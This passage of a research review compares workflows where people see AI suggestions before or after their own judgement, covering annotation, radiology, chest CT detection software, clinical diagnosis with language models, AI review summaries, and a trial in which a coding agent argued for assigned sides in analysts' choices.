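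With suggestions, people took 23% less time, 146 seconds per video instead of 190. Agreement between pairs of annotators rose from 0.62 to 0.67, on a scale where 1 means identical labels and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Most of the increase seems to have come from closer agreement on when events began and ended. The spread of start times fell by 27% and that of end times by 42%, but the variety of labels hardly changed, and people differed more in how many events they found.

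Agreement about when an event ends is probably a real gain, since few uses of the labels depend on a second or two. Agreement about whether behaviour is abnormal would be more worrying, because people can reasonably disagree about that, and a shared answer might just be the AI's. The volunteers left only 24% of suggested events unchanged and relabelled half, but they never deleted one, which suggests they worked within the AI's outline of the video instead of making their own.

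The pilot can't show whether the AI's suggestions made labels more accurate, because nobody knows the right answer for such videos. Gutiérrez and colleagues compared each person's labels with the consensus of all six annotators and found about the same agreement with and without suggestions. But that consensus included labels made with the AI's help, so it could have included errors that the AI had spread to several people. Xu and colleagues had a similar problem in their work on faces, although they used equal numbers of assisted and unassisted labels for each clip and had an expert review the result.

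Shared error is most serious when the AI leaves a target unmarked. If two people search independently and each misses 10.2% of targets, both will miss only about 1%, or half a target out of 50. If the AI leaves five of the 50 unmarked and both people check only the images it has marked, both miss all five. They agree perfectly on the images they skipped, and a third checker who sees the same marks would miss the same targets. Beck and colleagues warn that agreement can overstate quality for this reason, and cite earlier work in which errors were more systematic and less random with pre-marking.

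To tell the two kinds of agreement apart, someone has to label a sample without seeing the marks, including images the AI did not mark. This takes a lot of work when targets are rare. In the earlier example, about 9,460 unmarked images contain five targets. A person who searched 1,000 of them perfectly would have a 57% chance of finding none and might conclude that the AI misses nothing. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, they would have to search about 4,300, nearly half of the images that pre-marking was supposed to save them from searching.

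## Experiments with professionals who read medical images

The participants in most experiments so far were members of the public or students, judging cases they had no training for. Radiologists have more reason to trust their own first reading, so the order could affect them differently. Only a few experiments have tested both orders with medical professionals. One of the most detailed is the 2022 study of veterinary radiologists by Fogliato and colleagues.

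### Veterinary radiologists and X-rays of dogs

The 19 participants worked for Mars, a pet healthcare company, and had a median of nine years' experience. Each participant checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings, making 1,320 judgements. The AI gave its confidence that each finding was present, and a red triangle flagged findings with a confidence of 60% or more. The AI did not show where in the image a finding was.

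Eleven radiologists worked AI-first and saw the AI's output together with the X-ray. The other eight worked human-first: they answered all 33 questions, clicked a button to reveal the AI's output, and could then revise their answers.

AI-first readers marked 71% of the flagged findings as present, compared with 65% for human-first readers. Over all findings, AI-first readers agreed with the AI 91% of the time and human-first readers 89%. Fogliato and colleagues report both differences as statistically significant, but they used one-sided tests and a threshold of 0.1 instead of the usual 0.05.

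To isolate the effect of the flag, the researchers compared findings just below the 60% confidence threshold with findings just above it, which should look similar in the images. AI-first readers marked 20% of the findings just below the threshold and 48% of those just above it, while human-first readers marked 25% and 40%. Human-first readers answered before they saw any flags and added few findings afterwards, so most of their 15-point jump probably reflects differences between the findings. The AI-first group's jump was 13 points larger, and that difference is a better estimate of how much the flag influenced people who saw it first than their full 28-point jump.

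| | AI alone | AI-first | Human-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all findings | 94% | 91% | 90% |
| Present findings missed | 18% | 16% | 17% |
| Absent findings reported | 6% | 8% | 9% |
| Accuracy, critical findings | 95% | 94% | 92% |
| Critical findings missed | 9% | 14% | 15% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right (clearer findings) | – | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong (clearer findings) | – | 62% | 66% |

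Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two groups. Only 7% of the findings were present, so someone who marked nothing would have scored 93%, higher than either group.

The last two rows cover findings on which the lead radiologist expected colleagues to agree most. AI-first readers did slightly better when the AI was right and slightly worse when it was wrong. Because the AI was right far more often, they gained more right answers than they lost. If the AI were right on 95% of these findings, for example, AI-first readers would gain about 19 right answers per 1,000 and lose about 2. The gain came from reporting fewer findings that were not there. When the AI was right, AI-first readers missed slightly more of the findings that were present, 11% compared with 8% for human-first readers.

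When the AI flagged a critical finding, one that needs immediate care, the two groups marked it about equally often, 67% for AI-first and 65% for human-first. For other flagged findings, the AI-first group marked 76% and the human-first group 65%. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that radiologists put more effort into critical findings and so rely less on the flag. They made this comparison after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the analyses they had planned.

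The readers could also say that they would want a colleague's opinion. They did so for only about 1% of findings, but the two groups did so in different situations. When readers marked a finding that the AI had not flagged, AI-first readers wanted a second opinion 11% of the time and human-first readers 6%. For critical findings, the figures were 22% and 9%. When reader and AI agreed that a finding was present, AI-first readers wanted one less often, 1% of the time against 3%. AI-first readers seem to have decided whether a finding needed checking partly by whether the AI agreed with them. This would direct colleagues to the disputed findings, but mistakes made by both the reader and the AI would go unchecked. The estimates are rough because some readers never asked for a second opinion.

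Both groups spent just over three minutes per X-ray on average (189 seconds for AI-first and 191 for human-first). Readers varied so much that the experiment could have missed a difference of more than a minute. Human-first readers nevertheless felt that the AI slowed them down, rating it 2.5 out of 7 for making them faster, compared with 4.2 from AI-first readers. They also found it useful on 17% of images, compared with 36% for AI-first readers.

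The experiment was small, and Fogliato and colleagues estimated beforehand that they had about a 60% chance of detecting a one-point difference in agreement with the AI. They also had no independent proof of what was wrong with each dog. A finding counted as present if at least half of 10 to 13 other radiologists had reported it, and the researchers chose images on which those radiologists disagreed. A reader who correctly saw a subtle sign that most of those radiologists had missed would therefore have been marked wrong. Readers had only one image per dog and no medical history, and they knew that their answers would not affect any animal's treatment.

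### Which first answers the radiologists kept

After seeing the AI's output, the eight human-first readers changed only 70 of their 10,560 judgements, about 5% of those on which they and the AI had disagreed. Judging first therefore made the AI nearly irrelevant to their final answers, rather than helping them use it carefully.

A rough reconstruction of the disagreements from the published percentages shows that some of the refusals were sensible, so this is a less clear case of underreliance than it seems.

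| Type of disagreement | Left at the end, per reader | AI right | First answers changed to the AI's, all readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI flagged a finding, reader did not mark it | about 50 | at most 16 | 47 of about 450 (10%) |
| Reader marked a finding, AI did not flag it | about 94 | at least 78 | 18 of about 770 (2%) |

The limits in the third column follow from the number of findings missed. A typical human-first reader missed about 16 of the 91 findings, so no more than about 16 of the 50 AI flags they rejected can have been right. The AI also missed about 16 findings, so no more than about 16 of the reader's 94 extra marks can have been right.

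The readers were therefore mostly justified in refusing to add what the AI had flagged. Their more serious mistake was keeping marks that neither the AI nor most other radiologists supported. The red triangles drew attention to the AI's findings, but nothing similar highlighted findings that only the reader had marked. Prompting readers to reconsider might work better if it also covered these findings. However, some of them may have been real, since a majority vote determined which findings counted as correct.

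Doctors who read chest images may also prefer adding findings to withdrawing them. Li, Pehrson and colleagues (2021), in *The Added Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Physicians' Performance*, cite a study in which physicians were more willing to accept the AI's correction when they had missed something than when they had reported something that wasn't there. If this pattern is general, showing the AI's suggestion after the physician's own judgement will tend to raise sensitivity more than specificity.

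The design probably also discouraged readers from revising their answers. They had to return to a 33-question form they had just completed, and a flag did not show them where to look. One radiologist complained of spending "time searching for something" and then deciding it wasn't there.

### Doctors reading knee scans and heart traces

*Rams, Hounds and White Boxes* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023) tested both orders with doctors in two experiments and concluded that decisions were more accurate when the AI's suggestion came first. The results support this less clearly than the paper suggests.

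In one experiment, 12 Italian radiologists judged 240 knee MRI scans with advice from a simulated AI that was right on 80% of them. Each radiologist judged half the scans AI-first and half human-first. In half of each set, the advice came with a heat map, which coloured the parts of the scan that mattered most to the AI's answer. The table gives averages over all 12 radiologists, calculated from separate results for the eight more experienced and the four less experienced.

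| Accuracy on knee scans | AI-first | Human-first |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 84% | 85% |
| Advice with a heat map | 85% | 78% |

Averaged over advice with and without heat maps, AI-first readers did significantly better (p = 0.033). This advantage came entirely from the scans with heat maps, since the two orders did about equally well with advice alone. The final answers of human-first readers who saw a heat map were slightly less accurate than the group's unaided first answers, about 80% of which were right. Cabitza and colleagues found that the maps made these readers more likely to accept the AI's advice, including when it was wrong.

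It is not obvious why a heat map would do this only after a first judgement. Each radiologist judged different scans in each of the four arrangements, so one set may have been harder than the others. No difference between any two individual arrangements was statistically significant.

The other experiment found a much larger gap. Cabitza and colleagues had 44 cardiology residents and specialists diagnose 20 electrocardiograms (ECGs), which are traces of the heart's electrical activity. They randomly assigned 23 readers to the AI-first group and 21 to the human-first group. The simulated AI was right on 14 of the 20 ECGs.

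| Accuracy on ECGs | Residents | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Human-first, before advice | 45% | 66% |
| Human-first, after advice | 63% | 68% |
| AI-first | 83% | 82% |

The AI-first residents were more accurate than both the AI, at 70%, and the other group's unaided first answers. The size of this result is surprising. Even if they accepted all 14 of the AI's correct diagnoses, they would have needed to diagnose about 43% of the other six ECGs correctly to reach their score, despite seeing wrong advice. That is nearly as high as the residents' unaided accuracy over all 20. They would have had to accept almost every correct suggestion and reject almost every wrong one on ECGs they could have diagnosed correctly alone.

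This result could have more ordinary explanations. The researchers chose which ECGs the AI would get wrong, and those six may have been unusually easy. The AI-first readers may also have been better diagnosticians. The groups had similar professional experience, but the AI-first readers never answered without the AI, so the study can't confirm that the groups were equally accurate unaided.

Cabitza and colleagues suggest that doctors who have committed to a diagnosis resist correct advice. They also suggest that advice seen first replaces a doctor's gut reaction and leaves more room for careful reasoning. Their experiments did not test either explanation. Despite their results, they recommend human-first workflows when a hospital introduces an AI, and periodically afterwards. The recorded first judgements would show whether the AI is helping and whether doctors are losing skill.

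*Five Degrees of Separation* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2025) again reported higher accuracy for AI-first than for human-first, with 84% against 77% on knee scans and 82% against 66% on ECGs. These figures appear to come largely from the same experiments as the earlier results, so the paper is not an independent replication. The ECG study has the same number of readers and traces and the same AI accuracy, and the knee study has the same number of scans, though it lists 14 radiologists instead of 12.

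### How readily experts revise

The 2025 paper also includes two studies in which doctors used only the human-first order. These show how often experts change their minds, but not which order is better. In one, 16 orthopaedists looked for spinal fractures on 18 X-rays. Their answers matched the AI's 61% of the time before they saw it and 75% afterwards. Assuming nobody abandoned an answer that the AI shared, they switched to the AI's answer in about 36% of disagreements. Their accuracy rose from 79% to 88%, although the AI alone was right 78% of the time.

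In the other experiment, 256 specialists and trainees assessed short videos of the digestive tract. Agreement with the AI rose from 74% to 81%, which implies a switch rate of about 27%. Accuracy rose from 77% to 80%, still slightly below the AI's 82%.

These switch rates are five to seven times as high as the veterinary radiologists' and close to the 35% rate among members of the public in Spillner and colleagues' student task. Expertise alone therefore doesn't explain why the veterinary radiologists kept almost all their answers. The orthopaedists were looking for a single kind of injury, whereas the veterinary radiologists had 33 findings to reconsider on every image.

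The ECG readers show that reluctance can also differ within a profession. In the human-first group, AI advice raised residents' accuracy by 18 points and specialists' by only 2. Specialists had less room to improve, but they still ended two points below the AI, which suggests that they rejected some useful corrections.

*Human-AI collaboration in large language model-assisted brain MRI differential diagnosis* cites a mammography experiment in which experienced readers, as well as inexperienced ones, tended to follow the AI's incorrect suggestions.

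### Concurrent and second readers in chest CT

Radiologists compared the two orders well before the current generation of AI, using computer-aided detection (CAD), older software that marks suspicious spots on a scan. Much of the work concerned lung nodules on computed tomography (CT) scans of the chest. Researchers compared CAD as a concurrent reader (AI-first) with CAD as a second reader (human-first).

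*Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging* reports that direct comparisons are limited and their results vary. It finds that concurrent reading is usually faster and only slightly less accurate.

AuntMinnie's *Lung CAD shows limited sensitivity gains, finds nodules radiologists missed* describes one of these comparisons, a 2007 study in which four radiologists read 50 chest CT scans twice. They first read the scans with the software's marks visible. About 14 weeks later, they read them without the marks and then checked the software's output. The sensitivity figures are for nodules larger than 4 millimetres.

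| | Sensitivity | Seconds per scan |
|---|---|---|
| No marks | 68% | 294 |
| Concurrent reader | 68% | 274 |
| Second reader | 75% | 337 |

Concurrent marks saved 20 seconds per scan but did not help the radiologists find more nodules. They may have found some marked nodules that they would otherwise have overlooked while missing unmarked ones, as people did in the pre-marking experiments. They may also have used the software mainly to finish sooner. (Li and colleagues swap the two modes when they report this study, so their review gives the opposite impression.)

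Second-reader marks helped, but they added reading time. The scans contained 180 nodules that the study counted as actionable. If the sensitivity figures apply to these, radiologists found about 13 more with second-reader marks than with concurrent marks. Second-reader use took about 53 minutes longer over the 50 scans, or roughly four minutes for each extra nodule. Some of the gain may have come from radiologists remembering the scans, because the second-reader session always came later. The "no marks" figures also come from the first pass of that session, when the radiologists knew that marks would follow.

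Matsumoto, Ohno and colleagues (2013), in *Computer-aided detection of lung nodules on multidetector CT*, found less reason for radiologists to search before seeing the computer's marks. Six radiologists, three of them still in training, read 50 scans containing 207 nodules, once in each mode. Concurrent reading, which shows the marks from the start, took 132 seconds per scan, over a third less than the 210 seconds for second-reader use. Detection scores, which rise when readers find more nodules and fall when they confidently report false ones, did not differ significantly (0.70 for concurrent reading and 0.72 for second-reader use).

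Other early results also conflict. AuntMinnieEurope's *Lung CAD performs best as second reader* reports that University of Verona researchers told a 2010 congress that second-reader CAD gave higher sensitivity than concurrent CAD but took significantly longer. Ridley's *Lung CAD shows promise as concurrent reader* reports that researchers at Kobe University, where Matsumoto worked, had found similar sensitivity, false-positive rates and reading times in both modes. AuntMinnie's *Concurrent lung CAD equivalent to second read* (2010) reports that by late 2010 a Kobe study had found concurrent reading much faster and about as accurate. The favourable results for concurrent reading therefore come mostly from Kobe.

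These studies agree more on reading time than on detection. Three of the four comparisons with a clear result on speed found second-reader use slower, and the other found no real difference. None found that concurrent reading detected more nodules.

Nair, Screaton and colleagues (2017) explain in *The impact of trained radiographers as concurrent readers* that second-reader CAD takes longer than concurrent reading, which takes a single session, because the radiologist has to read the whole scan, send it to the software, and then go back to check each mark.

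Nair and colleagues tested pre-marking by people instead of software. Radiographers, the staff who operate the scanners, marked nodules before a radiologist read each scan. Four radiologists read scans from 369 people in a British lung cancer screening trial. The thoracic imaging guide cites the study alongside the CAD comparisons, but the study compares pre-marking with unaided reading, so it can't show which order is better. It does show how much good marks can help radiologists in a real programme.

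| | Unaided | With radiographers' marks |
|---|---|---|
| Nodules found | 77.5% | 90.8% |
| False nodules per scan | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Radiologist's minutes per scan | 9.1 | 7.2 |

The averages hide large differences between the radiologists. One found 62% of nodules alone and 85% with marks, while another found about 90% either way. A third reported almost three times as many false nodules with marks as without, 1.38 per scan compared with 0.47. Radiologists saved some of the time by accepting the radiographer's entry instead of typing their own. The figures also exclude the radiographers' time.

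In these lung studies, radiologists decided what counted as a real nodule, so the reference standard was partly a matter of opinion, as it was with the dog X-rays. Colon scans allow a stricter test because doctors can check the results by looking inside the bowel with a camera. Taylor, Charman and colleagues compared the accuracy and speed of concurrent and second-reader CAD in *CT colonography*, using the findings of these camera examinations as the reference.

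### Looking only at what the software marks

The dog X-rays give an idea of what radiologists would gain and lose in first-reader use, where they check only the software's marks. They would have missed at least the 18% of findings that the AI missed, and more if they rejected correct flags, compared with 17% for human-first readers. But they would have avoided at least 78 of the roughly 111 false findings that each human-first reader reported.

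On these figures, it would probably have raised overall accuracy while letting more real findings go unreported. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A false report may lead to unnecessary treatment, while an overlooked critical finding may lead to death.

Radiologists may also start consulting the software first without anyone deciding that they should. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging* warns that younger radiologists on call might base their reports on the output of software approved only as a second reader, and that weaker training could leave them less able to challenge the software when it is wrong. A hospital that buys a human-first tool can't assume that its staff will keep using it that way, particularly at night, unless the software hides its output until they have recorded a reading.

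### Studies that compare AI only with no AI

Many more studies test whether AI helps, often using only one order, and they are easily mistaken for evidence about that order. Li and colleagues reviewed 38 studies of chest imaging and sorted them into concurrent-reader and second-reader designs. With AI, average sensitivity rose from 67.8% to 74.6% and specificity from 82.2% to 85.4%. But each study compared AI help with unaided reading, and the studies used different software, readers and diseases, so a larger gain among the second-reader studies would not show that second-reader use was better.

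In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence as a Second Reader* (Robert, Sathyamurthy and colleagues, 2025), fifteen doctors, nine of them radiologists, looked for lung nodules on 300 chest X-rays and then immediately looked again with AI. Sensitivity rose from 72.8% to 83.5%, while specificity hardly changed. The gain is equivalent to correcting about two-fifths of the cases they had missed, so these doctors were evidently willing to add findings after a first reading. No group took a second look without AI, so some of the gain may have come from looking twice.

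Other recent results are less favourable. EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading Without Improving Accuracy* reports a 2026 study in which five radiologists read X-rays from 1,200 patients, once without AI and once with each of four commercial systems. None of the systems consistently improved accuracy, and some radiologists produced more false positives with certain systems. Three of the five radiologists read faster with AI, by 6 to 17 seconds per case.

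*Third annual transplant AI symposium* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI help did not improve the performance of 227 radiologists on average, even though the AI alone did better than 78% of them on a standard measure of accuracy. The researchers attribute this to automation neglect, giving the AI's output less weight than it deserves. The veterinary study is therefore not the only one in which people were reluctant to use good advice.

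*Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (2025) compared three ways for residents and medical students to write chest X-ray reports: by hand, with a structured form, and with a form that an AI had already filled in. The AI alone did better than the people it assisted. The paper suggests that the choice between concurrent and second-reader output could strongly affect how radiologists use AI, but leaves this to future research.

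That choice needs testing again with current software, because the chest CT comparisons above date from 2013 or earlier. Checking false marks takes up part of the extra time in second-reader use, so a system that produces fewer of them should reduce that time. If the system were also more accurate, refusing its corrections would do more harm on average, which matters most where experts revise as rarely as the veterinary radiologists did.

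## Experiments with language-model assistants

In most of the experiments so far, the AI gave a label, a number or a mark. A language model can also explain its reasons, answer questions and respond to what the user has typed, which could strengthen or weaken the effect of order. Reasons give people something to check, which may be why seeing the AI's answer first did little harm to scores in the alien puzzles. But a fluent argument for a wrong answer may mislead people more than a bare label would, and it may also persuade people who have already given their own answer.

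An AI's reasons for its advice can also be false. *When you work with intelligent machines* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a trial in Pakistan in which Qazi and colleagues planted errors in an AI's advice to doctors. In one case, the AI supported the wrong diagnosis by citing a test of muscle activity that the doctors had never seen. All 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate an AI's answers, and each then worked through six written cases. Doctors with access to wrong advice on three of the cases averaged 73.3% on a diagnostic reasoning score, compared with 84.9% for doctors whose advice was accurate throughout. If the two groups did equally well on the other three cases, the errors lowered scores by about 23 points on the cases where they appeared.

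Letting people decide when to ask for AI advice may not protect them from bad advice. In the five experiments of *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, 3,132 people answered questions on which the AI's advice was deliberately wrong. "I don't know" answers almost disappeared, whether people had to request the advice or were shown it automatically. People with access to the advice were right about a third as often as people without AI, but nearly twice as confident. Neither these experiments nor the trial in Pakistan compared AI-first with human-first decisions.

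### Doctors' diagnoses with the AI first or second

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared AI-first and human-first workflows. The figures here come from the 2026 journal version. In the study, 70 American doctors, almost all in internal medicine, had an hour to work through up to six written cases. For each case, they weighed the evidence for and against possible diagnoses, chose a final diagnosis and listed the next steps. Two other doctors graded the answers without knowing which workflow had produced them.

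The AI was GPT-4, a 2023 model, with special instructions. In the AI-first group, 27 doctors read its diagnoses and its suggestions for next steps before giving their own. In the human-first group, 43 doctors answered using conventional resources, then saw the AI's analysis and could revise their answers. In both groups, the AI also produced a table that listed its diagnoses beside the doctor's, with the points of agreement marked and a critique of each diagnosis. Doctors could then discuss the case with the AI.

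| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Human-first, before the AI | 75% |
| Human-first, final answer | 82% |
| AI-first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Both orders improved on conventional resources, and the three-point difference between them was not significant. The confidence interval ran from about 2 points in favour of human-first to 8 points in favour of AI-first, and the trial was designed to detect a difference of 10 points, so it can't rule out a modest advantage for AI-first. Neither group showed complementarity, although the AI's lead over the doctors was not significant either.

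The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher than the human-first group on the final diagnosis and next steps (p = 0.026), the part of the answer that would affect a patient. The two groups scored almost identically on weighing the evidence. The evidence for AI-first is weaker than it looks because the AI-first doctors never answered without the AI, so nobody can check that the two groups were equally good. More than half of the AI-first doctors also came from one hospital, compared with about a third of the human-first group. Everett and colleagues describe their results as generating hypotheses rather than confirming them.

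Part of the difference may have come from the AI rather than the doctors. Everett and colleagues checked a random sample of 58 cases for overlap between the doctor's first three diagnoses and the AI's supposedly independent analysis. All three diagnoses appeared in the AI's analysis in 48% of human-first cases and 3% of AI-first cases. For next steps, overlap was complete in 52% of human-first cases and 24% of AI-first cases. The human-first doctors had typed in their answers before the AI analysed the case, and these answers apparently anchored its analysis. Reif and colleagues' concern about people mentioning their own view when they ask for advice evidently applies to chatbots too.

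This is a serious problem for a human-first workflow. An AI that repeats a doctor's mistake can't correct it, and its agreement may make the doctor more confident. In the yes-or-no formula, changing the order was supposed to affect only *a* and *b*, the rates at which people adopt right and wrong advice. Here it probably also reduced the number of cases in which the doctor was wrong and the AI was right. A seemingly simple remedy is to have the AI analyse the case in a separate conversation, without seeing the doctor's answer, then store the result and show it only after the doctor has answered. The trial didn't test this.

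Unlike the veterinary radiologists, the human-first doctors were willing to revise their answers. After they saw the AI's analysis, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%. Fourteen of the 43 doctors never asked the AI anything beyond the required input, but all 14 still changed something. The table of disagreements may have helped, because it showed doctors which parts of their answer to reconsider.

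Judging first took longer, at 688 seconds per case compared with 631, but the difference was not significant. When Everett and colleagues left out six doctors who had not followed the instructions on every case, the difference grew to 92 seconds and became significant. All six were in the human-first group, so leaving them out may have made the two groups less comparable. Some had pasted the case into the AI without their own answers, which suggests that people will skip the first judgement if the software lets them.

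How the AI presented its advice may have mattered more than the order. In a 2024 trial with the same cases and scoring, doctors who used an ordinary chatbot did not improve significantly, although the AI alone did about as well as in the later trial. Everett and colleagues credit their special instructions for the improvement in their own trial. However, the two trials involved different doctors, and those in the later one might have been more used to chatbots.

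### Right and wrong advice for student teachers

Everett and colleagues don't report separately how doctors did when the AI was wrong. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, designed an experiment around that question. The participants were 240 trainee teachers at one Chinese university. For each of 12 classroom scenarios, they chose one of four teaching plans and one of four reasons for it. An answer counted as right only if both choices matched those of an expert panel.

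One scenario described a pupil who rarely spoke up in class but took notes, finished tasks and participated in other ways. The experts judged that silence alone did not show that the pupil was disengaged. The misleading advice was to treat the silence as proof of disengagement and to call on pupils at random.

Yan drafted the advice with GPT-4 in December 2025 and then edited it, so that everyone with the same version of the test read the same text. Six pieces of advice were right and six were misleading. Half of each AI group got right advice on the scenarios where the other half got misleading advice, so unusually hard scenarios can't explain the results. The human-first group answered, read the advice and answered again. The AI-first group read the advice with the scenario, answered, and could then review that answer. Both groups therefore had a chance to reconsider their first answer,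 a precaution that many human-first studies lack.

With misleading advice, the human-first group's odds of a right final answer were 91% higher than the AI-first group's (95% confidence interval 41% to 159%). If 40% of the AI-first group's answers were right, for example, about 56% of the human-first group's would be. The human-first group's odds of copying both the wrong plan and the wrong reason were also 60% lower. With right advice, their odds of a right answer were 18% lower. That difference was not significant, but the interval ran from 40% lower to 13% higher, so judging first may have reduced accuracy when the advice was right.

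Half the advice was misleading, far more than most people would tolerate from a real assistant. If AI-first teachers are right 40% of the time with misleading advice and 70% with correct advice, Yan's estimates, taken at face value, imply that judging first would add about 16 percentage points when the advice is misleading and lose about 4 when it is correct. Human-first would then be more accurate overall only if fewer than about 79% of the AI's recommendations were correct. This threshold is rough because it depends on the assumed starting scores and on an estimated loss with correct advice that could be zero.

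The protection also lasted until the final answer, unlike in Agudo and colleagues' legal cases. This may be because Yan's participants had to choose a reason as well as a plan. Someone who has just decided that note-taking shows engagement has a specific objection to advice that ignores the notes, but rating guilt as "low" may not give someone a similar objection. This explanation is a guess, because Yan did not measure how participants reached their answers. The participants also read a fixed text and could not ask questions or argue with it.

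### Summaries read before or after the sources

Language-model summaries increasingly appear above the material they summarise. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested whether this placement matters in *First Impressions*, using the AI summaries of customer reviews on Amazon. Their 278 American participants imagined buying a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags for a friend. For each product, they read the description, then either the AI summary or a set of customer reviews, and then the other. After each step, they rated the product and how likely they were to buy it on five-point scales.

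Wang and colleagues varied whether the summary and the reviews were positive or negative. They made opposite versions of a summary by changing its wording, for instance from "fast" autofocus to "slow". Some participants therefore read a summary that contradicted the reviews.

The order was the most important factor. AI summaries had more influence when people read them before the reviews, whereas the reviews had about the same influence in either position. Whichever source people read first anchored their opinion, and only the reviews could shift an opinion anchored by the other source. When the two conflicted, people sided more with the reviews. They also consistently rated the reviews as more helpful, even when the summary had influenced them more.

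The experiment measures influence rather than reliability, because a product rating has no right answer. It also doesn't strictly compare AI-first with human-first, since everyone recorded an opinion of the product before seeing any AI text. They based that opinion on the seller's description alone, and a summary still had more influence when they saw it next than when they read the reviews first. For a person checking a summary of medical notes or legal documents, forming a quick first impression may therefore limit the summary's influence less than reading some of the documents first.

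The result is also mildly reassuring about AI-first workflows, because the reviews could still sway people who had read the summary first. But everyone in the experiment was shown the reviews. Wang and colleagues cite research in which people who saw an AI summary were less likely to click on the links that followed. People who don't open the sources can't use them to correct their first impression.

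### An agent that argues for one side

An AI agent does part of the work itself, such as writing and running code, so its suggestions arrive throughout a task instead of once. *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls*, published on 27 October 2026 by Anthropic, the developer of the language model Claude, questions the usual assumption that experts who work this way still make the decisions that matter. The full paper, *Who's Aligned to Whom?* by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports a randomised trial with 50 analysts experienced in causal inference, the statistics of estimating what effect something has.

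Each analyst used Claude Code, a coding agent, to estimate whether an advisory programme had made a fictional cooperative's farms more productive. They then recommended expanding the programme or ending it. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the four choices they faced on the way:

- measuring crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost
- comparing levels or changes over time
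- including all member farms or only those enrolled
- counting farms equally or by production

In each case, both options were defensible. The analysts did not know that a coin flip decided which one the agent would favour. The agent was told to make the best honest case for its side and to concede if the data clearly contradicted it.

The analysts chose the agent's side in 86% of these four decisions, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The coin flip for the final recommendation had a smaller effect, 17 percentage points, which was not significant. But the agent's sides on the four earlier choices predicted 82% of the recommendations, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. In a human-first workflow with an agent, people would therefore have to give their first view at each choice, because giving it only on the final recommendation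 would miss most of the influence.

The trial also tested analysts who had already taken a side. When the agent disagreed with them, they switched sides 60% of the time, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German news report. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that the published figure of 53 percentage points is how much more likely analysts were to switch when the agent disagreed than when it agreed. Together, the two figures imply that only about 7% switched when the agent agreed. Because the coin flip determined whether the agent agreed, its disagreement almost certainly caused most of the switching.

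People can therefore give up an early position when an agent argues against it, and they often do. The 60% rate is well above the 35% in Spillner and colleagues' student task, where the AI gave a prediction and at most a short explanation. But the trial had no agent that stated a preference without arguing for it, so it can't show that the arguments made the difference. Some analysts may simply have gone along with the agent that was writing their code. Both options were also reasonable, so analysts had little to lose by switching. Switching was therefore not overreliance, and analysts might have held out longer against advice they thought was mistaken.

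The early positions may still have had some effect. Over all four choices, reversing the coin flip changed the chance that an analyst would pick a given option by 72 percentage points, compared with 53 points where the analyst had taken a side. The agent had somewhat less influence over people who had committed themselves, which fits the tendency to stick to a first answer. However, analysts chose when to take a side, and those who did may have had stronger opinions or known more about that choice.

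There were also few such cases. KIberblick reports that in 77% of decisions, the agent stated its side before the analyst took one. The analyst could therefore have gone first in roughly 46 of the 200 analytical choices, and the agent would have disagreed in about half of those.

The trial did not compare the two orders. Participants did not have to record a choice and their reasons before hearing from the agent, so their early positions were whatever they happened to mention while they worked. The trial is good evidence that an agent that usually speaks first can determine most of an analysis, and that stating an opinion early is not enough to prevent this. It can't show whether requiring a first judgement would have worked better. Herdağdelen and colleagues also told their agent to defend a side, which ordinary agents are not told to do. Without that instruction, the agent chose the same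 five options in 91% of test runs, so ordinary agents may push all their users towards the same choices.

When the analysts explained their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. A reviewer who read only these explanations could easily think the analysts had reached their judgements independently.

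Keeping the agent out of the work would make analyses slower and more often flawed. IT之家 reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and that the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65 with AI. A human-first step could keep these benefits if it covered only the few choices that depend on judgement and the agent then wrote the code. The researchers suggest that agents ask for the analyst's view before giving their own, and that they present the best argument for each option.

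### Evidence without a verdict

An assistant can also supply evidence and leave out its conclusion. Google DeepMind researchers tested this in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). People checked whether AI-written statements were factually correct, with a second AI as their assistant. When the assistant showed its verdict, explanation and confidence, people relied on it too much. When it showed only search results and the evidence it had found, their trust better matched its quality.

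Showing people the material from the start, without an AI verdict, largely avoids the choice between AI-first and human-first. People don't have to work unaided, and they have no verdict to anchor on. Wang and colleagues' results also support this approach, because customer reviews could change opinions anchored by an AI summary, but a summary could not change opinions formed from reviews.

When the AI withholds its verdict, people who misread the evidence get no correction. In Kokje and colleagues' face-matching experiments, a similarity score alone seemed to give people little reason to change their minds. Withholding the verdict therefore does the most harm when the AI is much more accurate than the person, as a real model would have been on the student task.

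Evidence can also be one-sided. Anthropic's agent was honest, but it influenced analysts by presenting the case for only one option. An assistant that chose which search results to show could do the same without stating a conclusion, and people might be less suspicious of it. Asking the assistant for the best evidence on each side would help. Links to the original documents would also help, because people could use them to catch an invented test result like the one in the Pakistani trial.

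The method suits fact-checking because a relevant passage often takes minutes to find but only seconds to read. It is harder to apply to an X-ray, where the radiologist already has all the evidence and marking a shadow with a box already suggests that it is suspicious.

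## Re-analyses that keep human and AI judgements independent

In the workflows described so far, the person who sees the AI's answer also decides whether to follow it, often badly. The hybrid confirmation tree removes that decision altogether:

1. A person and an AI judge the same case separately, and neither has access to the other's answer.
2. If the two answers match, that answer is final.
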